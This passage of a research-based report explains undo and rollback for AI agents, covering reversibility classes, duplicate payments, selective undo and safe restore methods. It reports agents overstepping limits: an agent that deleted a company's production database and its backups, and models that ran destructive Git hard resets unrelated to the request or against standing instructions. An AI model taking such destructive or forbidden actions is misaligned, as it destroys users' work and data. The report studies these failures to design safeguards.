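| GA-Rollback | An assistant, subject to a confidence filter | The assistant, within a set limit |
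| WebRollback | A critic, after each action | A separate rollback component |
| Claude Code's rewind menu | The user | The user |

The maker of a harness can offer undo even if the company that trained the model no longer includes it in its own tool. Anthropic dropped `undo_edit` from the editor it released for Claude 4, but the harness built by Gupta and colleagues accepted the command from Claude models. A model may not use the command well, though, since it may have had little practice with it.

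Some harnesses already keep the records needed for rollback. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that logs file changes so they can be rolled back. Its harness passes an undo manager to the tools the agent calls and does the same for subagents, which are helper agents that work on part of a task.

In everyday programming, users make many of these decisions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their coding agents' logs. In sessions where agents wrote some of the committed code, only 59.4% of the code they produced made it into a commit, a saved version of the project. Users discarded 29.8%, and agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically after a user had asked them to redo something.

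Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The figures suggest that users often act as the evaluator, and they have an advantage over the reviewers in the research systems because users know what they wanted. However, these developers had chosen to install a logging tool, so they may not be typical. The discarded code also wasn't necessarily bad, since some of it may have been temporary and users can change their minds.

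However, people usually judge the work late. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour or more. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, so a user who rewinds the code after such a turn loses every change the agent made during it, including the ones that worked.

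## What rollback cannot undo and what it can destroy

Restoring a project's files doesn't reverse what the agent did outside them, such as emailing a customer, paying an invoice or changing a live database. It can also erase edits a colleague has made to the files since the checkpoint.

### Four degrees of recovery

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions by how reversible they are. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing, and the rest fall into four classes.

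| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | An edit to a private file that has a saved copy |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | A payment that the seller can refund |
| Hard to recover | Someone else has to help, or nobody knows how much work it will take | A deleted database that only the hosting company can recover |
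| Irreversible | Nothing can take the action back or make up for it | A confidential message that a stranger has read |

A refund returns the money, but both transactions stay on the statement and the customer may have gone without the money for a week. Zhai and colleagues give the similar examples of canceling a ticket for a fee and sending a second email to correct the first.

In the database example, from April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a small software company called PocketOS, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The same call to the company's hosting provider, Railway, also deleted the backups. The agent could not have restored the data itself. Railway at first seemed unable to recover it either, but had restored it within days, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent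 that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of old values can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

Few tools seem to meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something. They labeled 115 of those 203 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. Sufi then reviewed the 31 with help from an AI model, kept the label for one, and moved the other 30 to less reversible classes. The review shows how much a label depends on assumptions, such as whether anyone has already seen the change, but it is not an independent check because Sufi helped draft the labels.

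### When the context no longer matches the world

A harness can always roll back the agent's context because it stores that context, but it can't roll back changes to other people's inboxes, bank accounts or memories, which it doesn't control. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't remove this limit, since planning can't unsend an email.

Suppose an agent emails a customer about a late delivery, then discovers that it misread the order and rolls back to a checkpoint from before the email. Its files and context are consistent, but neither records the email. When the agent reaches the same point again, it may send a second email that contradicts the first, with no apology or explanation.

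Existing tools leave this problem to the developer. LangChain's *Use time travel*, a guide to the agent framework LangGraph, warns that replaying from a checkpoint repeats any model calls and requests to other services made after it, possibly with different results. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that this doesn't restore external services or information stored for the user or the whole application. AgentRewind restores only the working folder.

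Repeating an action after a rollback can also leave behind something that nobody is tracking. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that asks a service for a credential, such as an access key. The service creates one, but the agent fails before recording it. After a rollback, the agent asks again and receives a second credential. The first one still exists, but the agent no longer has the information needed to cancel it. The researchers found no general mechanism for always saving or reversing a checkpoint and every outside effect together.

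Zhai and colleagues tested a system that reverses what it can outside before cutting the context back. It handles users who change their minds partway through a task. The cost of returning to step k of an n-step run has two parts:

```
cost = compensation for steps k+1 to n
       + work abandoned in steps k+1 to n
```

Neither part gets smaller as the agent goes further back, so the most efficient place to resume is just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. The system reverses or compensates for the actions after that point, shortens the context to match, and plans the rest from the current state of the world. In simulated tasks such as arranging a trip, the results were about as good as those from restarting, and the system wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, every tool came with a label describing how reversible it was, so the agent didn't have to work that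 out.

Such systems are rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found some form of rollback in 27. The 27 include correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect, which is the rarest of the three.

### Paying twice

An agent can lose track of an outside effect even without a rollback. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice. An agent that has rolled back past a payment may also repeat the charge, but it has no error message to warn it that the first payment might have gone through.

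*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with lost confirmations. Two small Llama models attempted 12 tasks in simulated business systems, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. Each of the 2,880 trials paired a normal run with a matching run in which one confirmation went missing. The agent counted as recovered if it still finished the task and every required effect happened exactly once.

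```
recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded
                ----------------------------------------
                pairs in which the normal run succeeded
```

The models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but their recovery rate was only 46.7%. In 960 trials, a third of the total, the harness used naive retry, which repeats a failed request up to three times. This produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of those trials.

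Another third used duplicate-safe requests. The harness attached an idempotency key, a code it calculated from the task and the request's contents. A service that recognizes the key returns its earlier result instead of repeating the action. The recovery rate was 53.49% with keys and 42.77% with naive retry, but the researchers couldn't establish an overall advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the 10.72-point difference ran from 0.00 to 24.23, and the adjusted p-value was 1.00. Repeating the same 12 tasks many times gives little evidence of how the method would do on other tasks.

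The average also combines very different results across services. Only three of the 12 recognized the keys. On those three, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate, and the recovery rate for the subscription renewal rose from 40% to 100%. Six other services had no protection of any kind and accounted for all the remaining duplicates.

Newer models had the same problem. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, naive retry had a recovery rate of 21.5% and caused duplicates in 58.4% of trials. Keys raised the recovery rate to 33.2% when three services recognized them. When the researchers made all 12 services recognize them, the rate rose to 97.2% and there were no duplicates. Most of the failures therefore came from how the services handled repeated requests.

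An agent can also check whether an action has already happened before retrying it. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study and tested it with the newer models on four tasks, with faults at three moments. The table shows recovery rates.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
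| Keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Before anything has changed, the agent can safely repeat the request, and the method hardly matters. Checking helps most when the change is complete and only the confirmation is missing. A half-finished change is much harder to recover from. All the recoveries in the middle column came from one cloud task, where the agent could see that the new version of a service was already in place and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next attempt.

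*UndoBench* didn't test restoring checkpoints, partly because the harness can't take snapshots of remote payment and cloud services. The keys that services use to detect duplicate requests may work less well after a rollback than after a simple retry. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents make different requests after a restore, which can get past duplicate detection. If the agent rewords a payment's description, a key based on the request's contents will change too, and the service will treat the request as a new payment.

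### Undo commands that restore almost everything

Undo can also be incomplete even when all the changes are on the user's own computer. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools for Git and the database program SQLite, tried to reverse their effects, and compared the results with the starting state. They tested 16 situations with two sample texts each, enough to show that an undo command can fail, but not how often.

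After an ordinary Git commit, Git's soft reset command restored the branch, the files and the list of changes waiting for the next commit. After a commit that completed a merge, it restored everything the researchers measured except the markers Git keeps to identify a merge in progress. If the agent then committed the files again, Git would record an ordinary commit with no link to the second branch. The researchers' draft label had called commits exactly restorable without mentioning this case.

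SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command can undo only changes that the program hasn't yet made permanent. The tool in the test made every update permanent before it returned, so `ROLLBACK` couldn't undo any of them.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. In a separate test, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An agent that knows only that browsers can reopen closed tabs could lose a user's draft.

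### Removing one edit and keeping the next

A complete, accurate restore can still be the wrong thing to do. Suppose an agent updating a shop's information page mistakenly changes the return period from 30 days to 3 (edit A). A colleague then extends the opening hours (edit B).

```
Before A            After A            After B
Returns: 30 days    Returns: 3 days    Returns: 3 days
Open: 9 to 5        Open: 9 to 5       Open: 9 to 6
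```

Restoring the snapshot from before A corrects the return period but also changes the closing time back to 5. Selective undo would remove A and keep B, producing a page with a 30-day return period and hours of 9 to 6, a combination that no earlier version had.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, separated the agent's changes from later changes by others and removed only the agent's. Each method's result was the same across all four versions of the file they tried.

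| Later change | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | File left alone, mistake included | Mistake removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | File left alone, mistake included | File left alone, mistake included |

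Databases and Git had similar problems. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted that row, but a check that the database was back in its original state would have passed. In another, a colleague committed work after the agent did. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

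A merge compares lines of text and doesn't check whether a later edit depended on an earlier one. In the billing function, removing only the mistaken division left the delivery fee wrong. The code therefore needs testing after a selective undo, even when the merge reports no conflict.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the *UndoBench* team, compared several forms of selective undo for agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. In each of 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed the agent's modification, and the system had to remove the modification without disturbing the later change.

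A full snapshot saved the entire harness, while an effect-scoped snapshot saved the old values of only the parts the modification changed. With EvoUndo, a language model wrote a recovery program for each modification and specified what to save beforehand. The table shows how many of the 300 tasks each method completed, grouped by where the later change occurred.

| Method | In a different part of the harness | In the same part |
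|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 (100%) | 159 (53.0%) |
| EvoUndo | 243 (81.0%) | 131 (43.7%) |

The full snapshot was bound to fail because it always erased the later change. The effect-scoped snapshot beat EvoUndo in both columns and succeeded in every case where EvoUndo did. Both methods did much worse when the later change was in the same part of the harness, such as another item in the same list. Restoring an old copy of the list would remove the new item along with the bad one.

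Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo for cases where saving and restoring the old value isn't enough, but they haven't shown that it does better there. They compared the two methods only on data held in memory, with no outside services. For settings and similar data, saving the old value of whatever the agent is about to change is simpler and worked better.

Selective undo matters even more when later actions cost money. Under the rule that Zhai and colleagues tested, an agent that booked the wrong flight and then the right hotel would return to the point before it booked the flight and cancel both. The user could pay a second cancellation fee for the hotel, even though that booking was correct.

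### Agents that reset too much

Agents can also cause damage by choosing an undo command that discards too much. The Git command `git reset --hard` makes the project's tracked files match a chosen commit and discards any uncommitted changes to them, whoever made them. An agent that uses it to remove its own last edit could also erase a morning of the user's uncommitted work.

Reviews of coding sessions suggest that this risk is real. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on Java projects with simulated users, and GPT-5.4 reviewed each session. In its 32 sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sometimes ran risky Git commands unrelated to the request, including hard resets. Ten of the reviews described sessions that fell into loops of failed patches or destructive edits, in which the commands included hard resets and repeated file restores.

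The published summary doesn't give the number of hard resets or show that any of them destroyed work someone needed, and no person checked each review. About a fifth of the model's calls to the editing tool failed, which may be one reason for the resets. An agent that can't make a small correction may turn to a command that resets everything.

Written rules don't always prevent this. Bui reproduces instructions that require an agent to ask before a hard reset and to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since they may be a user's unfinished work. But *OctoBench* (2026) describes two models that ran hard resets although their standing instructions prohibited it. In both cases the user had asked for the reset, so the models' instructions conflicted. One of them, Doubao-Seed-1.8, first set uncommitted changes aside, then removed the last three commits and recommended a command that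 deletes files Git isn't tracking.

A reset is much safer in a loop like Karpathy's *autoresearch*, where it removes one committed experiment, as long as nobody else is working in the same folder.

### What a usable undo must guarantee

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. The earlier state must be saved before the action, in a place the action can't reach. Their system requires confirmation that a copy exists. When the researchers made copying impossible, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them and the database in the same call. Railway has since broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, which gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion and cancel it.

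Recovery programs also need testing. In the main *EvoUndo* experiment, a model produced 478 useful modifications to its harness, but 197 of them (41%) came with recovery programs that failed when the researchers tried them from a range of starting states. The model repaired 180 of the 197 when it had a larger set of recovery operations to choose from. On a new set of tasks, increasing the number of trial states from 2 to 20 reduced wrongly approved programs from 16.8% to none, but it also reduced successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

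To protect later work, the harness can check that the current state is still the one the agent left. Suppose an agent has changed a product's price from $20 to $2 by mistake. This database command restores the old price only if nobody has changed it since:

```
UPDATE products SET price = 20
WHERE id = 7 AND price = 2;
```

Waghmare and Sufi used conditional updates of this kind. These updates restored the old value when nothing else had changed or when someone had edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, the update did nothing and the newer value stayed in place. A person then has to decide what the value should be.

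Outside effects need a record that rollback doesn't erase. A harness could log every message and payment separately from its checkpoints and add that log to the restored context to show what the agent has already sent. It could also reuse the original idempotency key if the agent retries a payment, even if the request is worded differently. Zhai and colleagues suggest designing tools with a way to cancel their effects and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task. An agent that drafts ten emails and sends them only after the user approves can keep revising or discarding the drafts until then.
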